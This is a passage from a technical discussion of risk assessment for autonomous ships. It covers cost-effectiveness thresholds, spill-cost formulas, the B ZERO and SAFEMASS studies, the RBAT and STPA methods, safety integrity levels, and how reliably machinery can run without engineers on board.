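A risk between intolerable and negligible must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It is acceptable only if reducing it further would cost too much for the benefit. According to the guidelines, several researchers have shown that most risks in shipping fall in this range, though nobody has yet verified this for every type of ship. Germany and IACS wanted to add that a risk rating is valid only for a specific point in time.

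The test divides the cost of a safety measure by the number of deaths it should prevent. The guidelines had long used a threshold of US$3 million per death averted, which also covers the injuries and ill health that usually accompany deaths. Germany and IACS, supporting an earlier Norwegian proposal, asked IMO to raise the threshold to US$8.7 million, based on 2019 data.

The choice between the old and proposed thresholds can change a design. Suppose an independent power supply for the steering costs $400,000 over the ship's life and is expected to prevent 0.08 deaths. At $5 million per death averted, it fails the test under the old threshold but passes under the proposed one. IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee* (2024), a summary of the session that approved the new revision, mentions updated methods, references and a flow chart but not the threshold. An applicant should therefore state which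 threshold the calculation uses.

A net version of the test first subtracts the money the measure saves, for example by reducing damage to the ship. If the power supply saves $200,000 this way, its net cost is $2.5 million per death prevented, and it passes at either threshold. Germany and IACS recommended trying the gross version first, because an analyst who favours a measure can overestimate its savings. They also warned that ranking measures by cost per death prevented favours cheap ones that hardly reduce the risk.

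Neither version of the cost test works well once the crew has left. If 0.07 of the 0.08 deaths would have been among the crew, the same power supply on a crewless ship prevents only 0.01 deaths. Its gross cost is then $40 million per death prevented, so it fails the test by a wide margin. The people on the bridge are just as exposed to a steering failure as before, but they no longer benefit from the owner's need to protect a crew. An Administration that relies on the cost test alone could approve a crewless ship that is more dangerous to everyone else than the ship it replaced.

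### What a spill is worth

For oil, the 2018 guidelines include a formula that economists and engineers fitted to the recorded costs of past spills. In 2009 US dollars, with V as the spill's size in tonnes, it is

cost = 67,275 × V^0.5893.

The *Wakashio* spilled about 1,000 tonnes of oil. Raising 1,000 to the power 0.5893 gives 58.6, and the cost comes to about $3.9 million. A second version of the formula, fitted only to spills larger than 0.1 tonnes, is 42,301 × V^0.7233, where V is the spill size in tonnes. It gives about $6.3 million for the same spill. The analyst can multiply the result by factors for uncertainty and for society's willingness to pay extra to avoid spills.

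Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the size of a spill raises its cost by only about half. The formula also takes only size into account, so a thousand tonnes spilled in a mangrove lagoon costs the same as a thousand tonnes that breaks up in open water, which can't be right. The guidelines acknowledge that the best formula depends on the study, and there is good reason to look for a different formula if the ship will pass close to a reef.

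Even a correct spill cost would only determine how much is worth spending on prevention, not how often spills may happen, and the amount is small. If a safety measure halves the frequency of a 1,000-tonne spill from once in 1,000 ship-years to once in 2,000, the first formula values it at about $2,000 a year, or $50,000 over 25 years. That would hardly pay for a serious improvement to a ship's propulsion. The comparison with a conventional ship is stricter, because an autonomous ship fails it if spills become more frequent, however little they cost.

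### B ZERO: one bridge with an officer and one without

The comparison requires an estimate of the risk of a ship that has barely sailed, though it sounds simpler than the absolute limits. *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge* (Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues, 2023) makes such an estimate for B ZERO, a publicly funded German project. Its software is meant to navigate a cargo ship for up to eight hours in the open sea with no officer on the bridge. The crew stays on board, and the software calls an officer when it meets a situation it can't handle.

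The team identified 27 hazardous conditions and built 63 fault trees to estimate how often each part of the system would fail. They used the results in event trees, which start from one event, such as a blackout, and branch according to what works or fails next. The branches cover whether the software detects the other ship, whether an officer takes over if it doesn't, and whether the other ship gets out of the way. For the conventional bridge, the team adapted trees from earlier research on unmanned bulk carriers. They matched the order of events in the two sets of trees so that differences in the results would come from the bridge rather than from how the trees were drawn.

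They compared only frequencies. Since the ship, its fuel and the number of people on board were the same in both cases, they assumed that the consequences of an accident would be the same too. The results, rescaled here to chances per 10 million, were:

| Accident and starting event | Conventional bridge | Unattended bridge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, blackout | 1.17 | 3.44 | 2.9 times higher |
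| Collision, machinery failure | 11.1 | 3.70 | 3.0 times lower |
| Collision, both | 12.2 | 7.14 | 1.7 times lower |
| Foundering, both | 79,600 | 7,570 | 10.5 times lower |

Yildiz and colleagues describe the unattended bridge as safer by an order of magnitude, except for collisions after a blackout. That is true of foundering (filling with water and sinking), but the combined figure for collisions falls by only about 40 percent. Even that reduction is uncertain, because each tree includes sequences in which the starting event doesn't happen, so adding the trees together may count collisions in normal operation twice.

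The absolute values are harder to believe. For the conventional bridge, foundering is estimated to be about 6,500 times as likely as collision, which is very different from real shipping. Many of the failure probabilities came from older literature, including a 1987 study of leaking pipes in nuclear reactors, and those for the software came from preliminary tests and expert opinion. Errors that affect both bridges equally will partly cancel in a ratio, but errors in the software probabilities won't, because only one of the bridges includes the software.

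The argument for leaving the bridge unattended is that an accident requires both the software and then the officer it calls to fail. This assumes that an officer just arriving on the bridge can understand the situation in time. The study estimates the probability of a failed takeover at 4.8 percent, or about 1 in 21, and in its sensitivity analysis, takeover had more influence on collisions than any other part of B ZERO.

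The study identifies the weak point well. A blackout shuts down B ZERO, so the crew gets no timely warning of a ship on a collision course, which is why that one figure rises. A designer who doubts every number in the table can still act on this, for instance by giving the alarm its own battery. The method would need to change for an uncrewed ship, because the assumption of equal consequences would no longer hold.

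### Which conventional ship?

"Expected of a conventional ship" could mean the average ship now sailing, a ship that just meets the legal minimum, or a new and well-run ship on the same route. These can differ a great deal in safety, and the Code doesn't specify which one to use, so an applicant has an incentive to choose a less safe one.

An autonomous ship is best compared with the ship it would replace. A new electric container ship on a sheltered coastal route shouldn't get credit for being safer than a 25-year-old bulk carrier in the North Atlantic, because much of that difference comes from the route and the ship's age. But narrowing the comparison leaves less data. Suppose 300 conventional ships of the right type had three serious collisions in ten years. The observed rate is one per 1,000 ship-years, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9. The applicant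 and the Administration could therefore choose rates that differ by a factor of 14, both consistent with the record.

Choosing which years to include raises the same difficulty. A long period includes more accidents, but some happened before changes in equipment or rules made ships safer. Germany and IACS proposed that analysts consider whether changes in regulation, design, operation or construction have made old data a poor guide to current risk.

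Owners also fail to report some accidents, so Germany and IACS advised that a risk model should typically produce a higher figure than the historical record. Underreporting would also bias a comparison against autonomous ships. The Code calls for systems that log enough data to reconstruct what the ship did, so minor accidents and near misses will be easier to find on an autonomous ship than on a conventional ship whose crew didn't report them. The comparison is fairest for accidents that nobody can hide, such as sinkings, deaths and collisions with serious damage.

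The safety gain from removing the crew also depends on the type of ship. When a small cargo ship founders, the people who die are usually its own crew, and an empty ship is certain to prevent those deaths. Consistent with this, Jiri de Vos, Robert Hekkenberg and Osiris Valdez Banda used casualty statistics in *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea* (2021) and found that smaller cargo ships offered the largest improvement in safety. More of the potential harm from a large tanker in a busy strait falls on other people and on the coast, so an Administration could reasonably be quicker to accept evidence for the small ship than for the tanker.

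### From ship-years to hours

Accident statistics usually come per ship-year, whereas engineers specify failures per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so one serious collision per 1,000 ship-years is

0.001 / 8,760 ≈ 0.00000011 per hour,

or about 1.1 in 10 million. The starting rate here is an illustration and not a measured baseline. On the frequency scale that Germany and IACS proposed, an accident at this rate is "rare", something to expect once in the total life of several similar ships. A fleet of 200 would have one every five years.

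The result of the division depends on which hours the engineer counts. If the ship spends 60 percent of the year under way and can cause a collision only then, the rate is about 1.9 in 10 million per hour under way. Applying the lower rate, calculated over all hours of the year, to hours under way makes the requirement 1.7 times too strict, while applying the under-way rate to all hours makes it too lax.

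Danger also varies within a voyage. Suppose half of the collision risk arises in the busiest tenth of the year. The collision rate in those 876 hours is then 5.7 in 10 million per hour, nine times the rate in the rest of the year. A navigation system that works well on average could still perform worst in harbour approaches, so it makes sense to set a separate figure for each part of the voyage.

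These are all rates of accidents, not equipment failures, and a single accident can require several failures at once. Someone must divide the accident rate among the ship's functions before it can be expressed in the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective systems.

### Is it enough to be as safe as a conventional ship?

Parity, meaning the same level of safety as a conventional ship, is the Code's standard, but people disagree about whether it is strict enough.

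The best argument for parity is that a stricter standard can lead to more deaths. Take 1,000 conventional ships that have one serious collision a year between them, and suppose autonomous ships would have half as many. If a regulator insists on a tenfold improvement and this delays the new ships by five years, the fleet has 2.5 avoidable collisions. Nobody will blame the regulator, because the collisions involve conventional ships. This reasoning fits the Code's stated objective of avoiding unintended barriers to the technology. The argument depends on autonomous ships replacing conventional ones. If they add traffic instead, for example by moving freight from road to sea, their safety should be compared with that of the lorries they replace.

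The strongest argument on the other side is uncertainty. The accident rate of conventional ships is based on decades of sailing, while the rate for an autonomous ship comes from a model such as B ZERO's. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, a ship that appears to match a conventional one may be three times as dangerous. The mistake is more serious when many ships run the same software, since the fault could reach the whole fleet before anyone recognises it. Asking for an estimate three times better than parity is therefore a way to be reasonably sure of parity, rather than a demand for extra safety.

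A second objection would remain even with better evidence. Suppose a conventional ship causes 0.010 deaths per ship-year among its crew and 0.002 among everybody else (both figures invented). A crewless ship could kill six times as many outsiders and still match the total of 0.012. But people on ferries and bridges would be right to feel that the shipowner had shifted the crew's risk onto them.

The Code doesn't specify which total counts. Its chapter on risk assessment refers to risks to people on board, the environment and the ship itself. People on other ships and ashore are covered elsewhere, in paragraphs on fallback states and system design that refer to human life, other ships and infrastructure. An Administration can resolve this by applying parity separately to people outside the ship, so that lives saved among the crew can't offset lives lost elsewhere.

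Requiring autonomous ships to match conventional ships on risk to outsiders, with a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as experience accumulates, seems better than requiring parity alone or a tenfold improvement chosen because ten is a round number. For example, if conventional ships have one serious collision per 1,000 ship-years and the estimated rate for an autonomous ship could be wrong by a factor of three, that estimate should be no higher than one per 3,000 ship-years, or about 4 in 100 million per hour. The owner should still install any cheap measure that would reduce the risk further, because matching a conventional ship does not make the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable.

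## Dividing the target among the ship's functions

A target such as one serious collision in 1,000 ship-years applies to the whole ship, but different firms make the radar, steering gear and navigation software. Each firm needs to know how often its own product may fail.

The collision rates from different causes add up. For a target of 0.001 collisions a year, a designer might therefore allow 0.0004 for navigation errors, 0.0003 for lost steering and 0.0002 for lost power or propulsion, and keep 0.0001 in reserve for unforeseen causes (the figures are invented). Within each share, the designer multiplies probabilities, because a navigation error, for example, causes a collision only if every safeguard behind it also fails. This step causes most of the difficulty, because multiplying gives the right answer only if the safeguards fail independently of each other.

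### From the concept of operations to single actions

Dividing the target starts with the ship's concept of operations. One procedure for breaking that concept down is the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT). The Norwegian classification society DNV developed it for EMSA between 2020 and 2024 to help European governments judge preliminary designs. The version in EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022) has 20 steps.

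An analyst first divides the voyage into phases, such as arrival in port, and each phase into operations, such as docking. Docking needs functions such as manoeuvring, which consists of control actions such as adjusting the speed. The analyst then names the person or program that performs each action. If two share an action, she normally splits it until each part has a single performer.

She also names a supervisor, who can't be the performer. Under active supervision, a person watches the action throughout and can step in at any moment. Under passive supervision, the person only has to be close enough to respond when the system raises an alarm. A second program can also supervise, or there may be no supervision. EMSA expects job descriptions and procedures to include these duties, so listing them in the risk assessment isn't enough.

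Finally, she lists every other system the action depends on. For slowing down near a dock, these include the thrusters, the autopilot and the electric drive. From this list she can see whether a function and its backup share a part.

### How an action can fail, and how badly

The analyst applies a set of guidewords to each control action. If the action is "reduce speed when approaching the dock", the ship might not slow down at all, or it might slow down too late, too little or for too short a time. The thrusters might also reject the command. She then looks for causes, including cases where nothing breaks, such as EMSA's example of a ship without enough thrust for the strong currents in a particular area.

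The next step is to identify the worst foreseeable outcome, assuming the hazard is present and every safeguard fails. "Grounding" is too vague a description, because a reef and a sandbank do different damage. RBAT has five severity levels. For people, they range from one minor injury ("negligible") to more than one death ("catastrophic"), and a single death is "severe". For the environment, they range from a spill that stays on board to permanent damage over a wide area.

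In the docking example, the ship travels at no more than 5 knots, so the analyst expects injuries but no deaths and chooses the middle level, "significant". She may rely on the speed limit only if the concept of operations or a similar document includes it. EMSA also warns against using such limits to justify leaving out safety features. A ship not meant to sail in bad weather should still be able to cope with it, within reason.

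### What counts as an independent layer

Chapter 7 of the MASS Code calls for independent mitigation layers in proportion to the risk. The layers have to cover both single failures and events that disable several systems at once. Two radars that share a power supply would therefore need another layer that still works if that supply fails.

For the ship that fails to slow down near the dock, EMSA's example has two layers of protection, an emergency stop and an emergency anchor. The control system can also detect and correct some of its own faults. With all three in place, RBAT rates the mitigation as "high" and the remaining risk as "medium". The anchor is the more independent layer if the emergency stop uses the same thrusters that failed to slow the ship. But it has to be released in time, which the crew of the *Dali* could not do.

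RBAT gives only moderate credit for a system's ability to correct its own faults, because the error that causes a failure can also disable the recovery. For example, one part of a program may overwrite memory that another part is using. A watchdog (a separate timer that restarts a program when it stops responding) can recover the program if it crashes, but may not detect the fault if the program keeps running with wrong data. Controllers on separate hardware can reduce this problem by checking each other, but may not eliminate it.

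Each layer must also be able to deal with the original failure. EMSA describes a ship whose position-keeping system drives it off its station under power. The first layer is an operator who bypasses that system and takes manual control of the thrusters. If this fails, the next layer must cope with a ship that is still moving under power, so its designer should not assume that the operator slowed the ship down first.

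### One misread kayak, three methods

A ship's navigation system could detect a kayak with two people in it, classify it as floating timber, and hold its course without raising an alarm. Øie and colleagues used a mix-up between timber and kayaks as one of five scenarios in the second part of SAFEMASS, their study for EMSA. The failure is a good test of a method because no component has broken.

In RBAT, the analyst records a systematic failure with a catastrophic worst outcome, since two people could die. If the remote operator supervises passively, he acts only when an alarm sounds. This failure raises no alarm, so neither he nor anything else that needs one counts as a mitigation layer. Only the system's own ability to recover remains, and the risk is high. The designer could reduce it by requiring active supervision or adding an independent detector that raises an alarm when it disagrees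 with the classification.

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst names the loss to avoid and the hazard that leads to it, then draws a diagram of who or what controls the ship and what information each controller receives. Next, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, using categories much like RBAT's guidewords. Here the unsafe action is that the software doesn't turn the ship away from the kayak.

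The last step is to explain why a controller would behave like that. The software holds its course because it has classified the kayak as timber and detected no people. The remote operator could override it, but has no reason to if the screen labels the object "timber". The screen should therefore show the camera image next to the label, and the software should treat a doubtful object as a person. STPA is good at finding requirements of this kind, but it does not estimate how often the ship would hit a kayak.

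At the top of the SAFEMASS fault tree, the ship fails to avoid a collision, and five branches lead there:

- the ship and its operator fail to detect an object;
- they fail to analyse the situation, which includes classifying the object;
- they fail to plan a manoeuvre;
- they fail to carry it out;
- the remote operations centre can no longer supervise.

The misread kayak belongs in the second branch, where the system misclassifies an object and the operator doesn't notice. If the system misclassifies one kayak in 1,000 and the operator misses half of these errors, one kayak in 2,000 stays misclassified. These numbers are invented, because Øie and colleagues calculated no probabilities for their tree. They had no valid data for the events and did not trust expert estimates. The B ZERO team filled similar gaps with estimates.

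Both choices are defensible, but only a fault tree with numbers can be compared with a target in collisions per year. It is better to start with RBAT or STPA, because a fault tree contains only the failures the team thought to include, and a team looking for broken parts can easily overlook a failure such as the ship misidentifying a kayak.

### What the SAFEMASS tree adds

The second part of SAFEMASS covered three identical cargo vessels with nobody on board. Two people ashore supervised all three, one for the bridge and one for the engines. Øie and colleagues logged 50 hazards and built the tree from 45 of them.

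Detection, analysis, planning and action form a chain in which each step relies on the one before. An undetected object can't be analysed or avoided, so Øie and colleagues considered the reliability of detection particularly important. They also argued that classifying an object wrongly may be worse than being unable to classify it, since a failure to classify can trigger a request for help. Loss of supervision has its own branch because it removes the operator from all four steps. The cause could be a power cut, a lost link or an operator who has gone to lunch. The study considered an operator's lunch break far more likely than a fire or an attack that empties the building.

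The study groups its remedies into four risk control options:

- Make the navigation systems reliable, with several types of detector that are independent of each other and can test themselves.
- Make the operators' responses reliable, with training, clear alarms and screens that support quick understanding.
- Keep the remote operations centre available, with backup power, a second workstation elsewhere and limits on how many ships people may steer by hand at the same time.
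- Make sure that every ship in the fleet can enter a fallback state, which the study calls a minimum risk condition.

The requirements for navigation and supervision affect each other. A navigation system that fails more often needs more help from the operator, who then has less attention for the other two ships they supervise. A designer who relaxes the navigation requirement therefore has to tighten the supervision requirement, although a fault tree for a single ship may not show this connection.

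Under the fallback option, a critical event on one ship would put the others into a fallback state as well, and so would a blackout at the remote operations centre. This protects ships that nobody is watching, but it also lets one event ashore interrupt three voyages at once. The measure is worthwhile only if each ship has a safe fallback state available wherever it is.

### RBAT on three ships that exist only on paper

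In February 2022, DNV staff tested RBAT on three fleet concepts: ten small passenger ferries in Oslo, three short-sea cargo ships, and three larger car ferries with a crew on the bridge and engineers ashore. They held three half-day workshops and analysed the remaining functions at their desks. Two of the results in EMSA's report seem to support active supervision.

| | Small passenger ferry | Short-sea cargo ship |
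|---|---|---|
| Function | Navigation as a whole | Detecting vessels and objects |
| Failure | Values that are wrong but plausible, with no alarm | Hardware fault stops detection |
| Remote supervision | Passive | Active |
| Worst outcome | Several deaths | Several deaths |
| Independent layers | None | Operator intervenes; ship holds position; ship drops anchor |
| Risk | High | Medium |

Nobody can tell from this test how much of the difference between "high" and "medium" comes from supervision, because the two cases differ in three ways. The ferry had the more passive supervisor, but it also had a silent failure, and the team analysed its navigation as a single block. When a whole block fails, the analyst has to assume that any system inside it may be the cause, so fewer systems are left to serve as layers. With active supervision, the ferry's operator would at least have had a chance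 of noticing the error.

The rating's sensitivity to block size calls for caution, because an applicant who gets an unacceptable rating can divide the function into smaller blocks and may find more layers for each. EMSA recommends doing this, starting with a coarse analysis and using a finer one where the first finds a problem. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but a fault in the main control system can spread to all the blocks below it. An Administration should ask for a separate analysis of that fault, as EMSA also advises.

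Steering, propulsion and electrical power were harder for the team to handle because nearly every function and mitigation layer depends on them. Under a strict rule of independence, the analysts could seldom count more than one or two layers, so the risk of almost any deadly scenario came out as unacceptable. EMSA therefore changed the method so that analysts assume these essential functions keep working when they assess a failure elsewhere, and assess the loss of each essential function separately. The term "independent mitigation layers" also became "mitigation layers".

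EMSA argues that navigation and power rarely fail at the same time by coincidence, and that if losing power alone is acceptable, the rarer double failure is too. This holds for coincidental failures, but in a common-cause failure, losing power can disable navigation, propulsion and the anchor winch together. The change is safe only if the separate analysis of power counts all of those as lost. A company that uses RBAT to meet chapter 7 of the Code should expect reviewers to check that part of the assessment most closely.

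The tests also showed that two scenarios with the same rating could carry very different risks, because the version tested ignored how often a ship meets the hazard. A ferry that crosses a line of kayaks every ten minutes would get the same result as a cargo ship that meets kayaks once a month. EMSA left this problem for the next stage of the project. The method has since reached revision 4.2 (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025, *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description*), so the 2022 ratings come from an earlier version.

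The European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session*, drafted for IMO in 2023, proposed RBAT as suitable for assessing safety levels and equivalence. However, a rating of "medium" can't be compared with a conventional ship's accidents per ship-year. An analyst could rate a conventional ship the same way and compare the two ratings, but that would show only which ship has better safeguards, not how often either has a collision.

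### Safety integrity levels and ABS's categories

A supplier needs something more definite than "medium". Engineers often use IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels (SIL), each with a band for the average rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave the system unable to perform its safety function. For functions in continuous or frequent use, the bands are:

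| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them, in continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The standard has separate bands for functions that the ship needs no more than once a year, such as a system that puts out engine-room fires with gas. These bands limit the probability that the function fails when it is needed. SIL 2, for example, allows a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

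ABS instead assigns autonomous functions to risk categories that combine the consequence of a failure with the degree of supervision. The same collision-avoidance software can therefore fall into different categories depending on whether a person watches it all the time or nobody does. This is convenient early in a design, before failure rates are available. The weakness is that a company can improve a function's category by adding a supervisor, which makes the ship safer only if the supervisor would notice the failure. A supervisor might not notice that the software had misread the kayak.

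Hourly bands suit random hardware faults, whose rates engineers can measure on large numbers of similar parts, but not software design errors, which take effect only when something triggers them. If a ship whose program misidentifies kayaks moves from a route with one kayak a month to a route with fifty, the same program makes fifty times as many errors per hour.

IEC 61508 treats random hardware failures and software failures differently. Engineers calculate a rate for random hardware failures. For software, the standard sets out methods of design, checking and testing that become more demanding at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). A claim that navigation software "meets SIL 2" is therefore mostly about how developers built it, and doesn't mean that anyone has measured fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

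RBAT's history shows the same difficulty. EMSA's *Framework for Generic Risk Assessment Tool for MASS Concepts* (2020) defined risk as the frequency of a failure, multiplied by the probability that recovery fails and by the severity of the worst outcome. The DNV team warned in the same report that software failures would be hard to predict. By 2022 RBAT no longer used the frequency, and EMSA has since listed as a strength that the tool needs no probabilistic estimates. This makes the tool easier to use on a new design, but someone still has to supply the failure rate before anyone can check the ship against a numerical target.

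### Two thousand encounters a year

Suppose a ship meets other vessels 2,000 times a year in situations where one of them has to act to avoid a collision, and the target is 0.001 serious collisions a year. All the figures here are invented, and an applicant would replace the operator's figures with rates measured in tests of remote operators.

| Event | Chance | Events per year | Events per year with shared sensors |
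|---|---|---|---|
| Encounter | | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Navigation system fails | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Remote operator misses the failure | 1 in 10, or 1 in 2 with shared sensors | 0.2 | 1 |
| Other ship fails to avoid | 1 in 10 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| The ships collide | 1 in 50 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |

If the operator misses one failure in ten, the ship has 0.0004 collisions a year from this cause, or one every 2,500 years. This leaves 0.0006 a year of the target for steering, power and everything else.

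The last column describes a ship on which the operator sees the surroundings through the same cameras and radar as the navigation system. Whatever hides a boat from the software, such as salt on a lens, often hides it from the operator too, so he misses half of the failures. The rate rises to 0.002 a year, twice the whole target, although neither the software nor the operator has become worse at the job.

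Running the same calculation backwards gives the requirements. If the other values in the table stay the same, the operator can miss at most one failure in four before navigation alone uses up the target of 0.001. If the operator misses half, the navigation system can fail in at most 1 encounter in 2,000 to stay within that target. If navigation is allowed only its share of 0.0004, the limit becomes 1 in 5,000. A separate camera for the operator may well be cheaper than software that is five times as reliable.

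Separate sensors don't remove every connection between the layers. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 encounters happen in fog, and both of the year's navigation failures fall among them. The operator misses 40 percent of failures in fog and 6.7 percent in clear weather, which still averages 1 in 10 over all encounters. But the failures he needs to catch all happen in fog, so the rate is

2 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0016 collisions a year,

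four times the original result, with every average unchanged. The other ship's crew can't see well in fog either, so the true figure would probably be worse. An analyst can avoid this trap by doing the calculation separately for fog, darkness and heavy traffic, and adding up the results.

Counting the other ship as a layer is also debatable. Without it, the first version of the calculation gives 0.004 collisions a year, four times the target. The credit seems fair in a comparison with conventional ships, because their accident record also benefits from other crews getting out of the way. But the 1 in 10 should then reflect how crews react to an autonomous ship, which may not answer the radio as they expect. Kayaks are much slower than cargo ships, so the credit for them should be close to zero.

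The choice of layers also determines which safety integrity level (SIL) the navigation system needs. If the ship is under way for 60 percent of the year, or 5,256 hours, two failures a year come to about 0.00038 per hour. That is 38 times the limit for SIL 1, but the ship still meets its target if the operator and the other ship act as assumed. If the Administration did not count either of them, or the chance that the ships miss each other anyway, the system could fail only 0.001 times a year. That is about 1.9 failures per 10 million hours, which is within the SIL 2 band.

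This ship needs collision avoidance about every two and a half hours, so the SIL bands for failures per hour apply. A failure in 1 encounter in 1,000 could easily be rated SIL 2 by mistake, because it fits the SIL 2 band for functions that a ship rarely needs. A requirement for a supplier should therefore include the level, the number of encounters and the layers that the calculation relies on.

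## Keeping power, propulsion and steering available without engineers on board

However well navigation software plans a manoeuvre around another ship, the ship can carry it out only if its propeller turns and its rudder moves. On a conventional ship, engineers maintain the machinery and repair what breaks at sea. A ship without engineers has to reach the next port with whatever machinery still works.

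### What engineers do between ports

When a conventional ship's engine room is empty at night, an alarm wakes an engineer if a temperature or pressure passes its limit, so the machinery has to run unattended only until the engineer arrives. On a ship with nobody on board, the alarm goes to a person ashore, who can start a spare pump remotely but can't tighten a leaking joint.

For each job that engineers do at sea, the designer can remove the need for it, automate it or leave it for port. Most jobs need some of each:

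| Job at sea | Design it out | Automate it | Leave for port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fuel filters | Burn a cleaner fuel | Fit filters that flush themselves | Empty the sludge tank |
| Stop leaks | Weld pipes instead of bolting them | Close valves when sensors detect a leak | Repair the pipe |
| Restart after a blackout | Split the power supply so that one fault can't stop all of it | Start a spare generator and reconnect equipment in a set order | Repair the original fault |
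| Top up lubricating oil | Fit tanks that hold enough for the voyage | Refill from a reserve when the level drops | Refill the reserve |
| Replace a failed pump | Use a layout with fewer pumps | Switch to an installed spare | Replace the failed pump |

Automated remedies mostly contain a failure without repairing it. Closing a valve stops a leak, but it also cuts off whatever the pipe supplied. Restarting after a blackout can cause a fire if it reconnects a short circuit. An engineer can inspect the equipment first, whereas software needs sensors that can distinguish a short circuit from a harmless trip.

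Eriksen (2021), in *Autonomous Ships from the Perspective of Operation and Maintenance*, examined 7,205 near-miss reports to see how crews catch faults before they cause accidents, and found 481 incidents that could have become accidents. People noticed 87 percent of these, and alarms and instruments detected the rest. Equipment failure caused most of the fire and flooding incidents, and almost all of those would have been harder to stop on an unmanned ship.

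The 87 percent figure shows how much fault detection on today's ships depends on people noticing faults as they walk past. It doesn't predict how many faults an unmanned ship would miss, because crews are more likely to report something they noticed than an alarm that worked as intended, and an unmanned ship would carry more sensors.

Crews also cause few of the stoppages. Eriksen obtained one company's records of how long its 29 ships were off-hire, meaning unavailable to the customers who had chartered them. By the company's own classification, random failures and planned maintenance, surveys and drydocking accounted for 80 percent of that time. The categories that could include crew mistakes came to only 0.2 percent of total operating time. A ship without a crew would still have most of these stoppages.

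### A cooling system with and without a crew

A ship's engine depends on smaller machines, such as the cooling pump whose loss stopped the *Dali*'s engine. Eriksen and two colleagues studied a cargo ship's cooling-water system with and without a crew on board.

Eriksen and colleagues used reliability-centred maintenance, a method from aviation. The analyst lists what each piece of equipment has to do, how it can fail and what would follow, then chooses maintenance to prevent the failure. If no maintenance reduces the risk enough, the designer has to change the system. Analysts using the standard method assume that someone will repair a failure promptly. Eriksen and colleagues therefore assessed repairs separately and took account of the length of the voyage, since a backup machine can fail before anyone reaches the one it replaced.

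Preventive maintenance differed little between the crewed and unmanned ships, because most of it can wait for port. The difference came from repairs. Every piece of equipment in the study needed some form of extra redundancy to bring the unmanned ship's risk down to an acceptable level. Even then, the unmanned ship's risk for this system was at best equal to the crewed ship's.

The team had no records for the ship itself, so it took failure rates from a handbook on offshore oil and gas installations. Salt air, vibration and cramped spaces make the two settings similar. But people maintained the offshore equipment, which lowered its failure rates, so the same pump may fail more often on an unmanned ship.

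Sensors that warn of an approaching failure can help if the failure gives a measurable sign early enough. Suppose a bearing starts to vibrate five days before it fails. On a one-day voyage, mechanics can replace it at the next port, but with ten days still to sail, a remote operator can only run the machine more gently or switch to the spare.

### Moving the maintenance to port

Eriksen analysed 26,433 maintenance jobs on five gas tankers and found that they took an average of 14,311 hours per ship each year, equivalent to 8.3 full-time jobs. The ships spent 14 percent of their time in port. If all maintenance had to be done there, it would take 10.8 people working around the clock during every stay. In practice it would take more, because some time in port would be wasted.

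An unmanned ship doesn't need cabins, a galley or lifeboats for a crew, and removing such equipment would cut maintenance by 18 percent. Duplicating the main engine, steering gear and rudder would add 14 percent, leaving a net reduction of 4 percent. If the ship keeps basic accommodation so that a repair crew can sail with it when necessary, total maintenance rises by 4 percent instead. These figures assume that a second engine doubles the work on engines, which may be somewhat pessimistic. Even so, the owner probably wouldn't save the whole crew's wages, because mechanics ashore would have to be paid to do maintenance.

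Oil and gas terminals restrict maintenance, and mechanics can't easily dismantle a ballast pump while the ship needs it to load or unload. Maintenance is easier on a small ship with a fixed route. Eriksen found that maintenance took only 7 percent of the crew's time on a small ferry, which stayed in port every night.

Software or a remote operator could start a machine on an autonomous ship while a mechanic has a hand inside it. Under the maintenance and machinery chapters of IMO's MASS Code, it should be possible to isolate a system and check the isolation before work begins, and to block remote or automatic starts until the work is finished. The restart should allow time for computers to reboot. Between port visits, qualified people on board or ashore should be available to diagnose and correct faults.

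### How long an engine room can run unattended

MUNIN, a European research project on an unmanned bulk carrier, set a target of 500 hours, or about 21 days, without human intervention. A reliability requirement must specify a probability as well as a duration. If the failure rate is constant, an engine with no backup needs a mean time between failures of about 9,750 hours to have a 95 percent chance of running 500 hours without failure, and nearly 50,000 hours to have a 99 percent chance.

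Few owners have records of machinery running until it fails, because engineers usually step in first. In *A multinomial process tree for reliability assessment of machinery in autonomous ships*, Abaei, Hekkenberg and BahooToroody (2021) therefore inferred failures from the engineers' work. They counted planned maintenance as a sign of a non-critical failure and an unplanned repair as a critical failure that would have stopped an unattended ship.

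The model has a probability tree for each component. The first branch might give the chance that a healthy component deteriorates, and the next the chance that it then needs urgent repair rather than just maintenance. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of a critical failure. A Bayesian calculation starts with a range of plausible values for each branch and narrows it as records come in.

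In a simplified example, a fuel pump needs two unplanned repairs in 1,000 days. Its estimated rate is 0.002 critical failures a day, which gives it about a 4 percent chance of failing during a 500-hour voyage. Because this estimate rests on only two repairs, its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.5 to 14 percent. If the engine depends on 20 such components and none has a backup, it has an estimated 43 percent chance of finishing the voyage.

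*A probabilistic model to evaluate the resilience of unattended machinery plants* (Abaei, Hekkenberg and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to spare units. For a merchant ship on short European routes, it compared an engine room with spares for its high-risk components to one without. *On reliability assessment of ship machinery system* (BahooToroody, Abaei and colleagues, 2022) also used a Bayesian model to estimate how long such a ship's machinery could run unattended. The three research teams overlap, so agreement between their models would not be independent confirmation.

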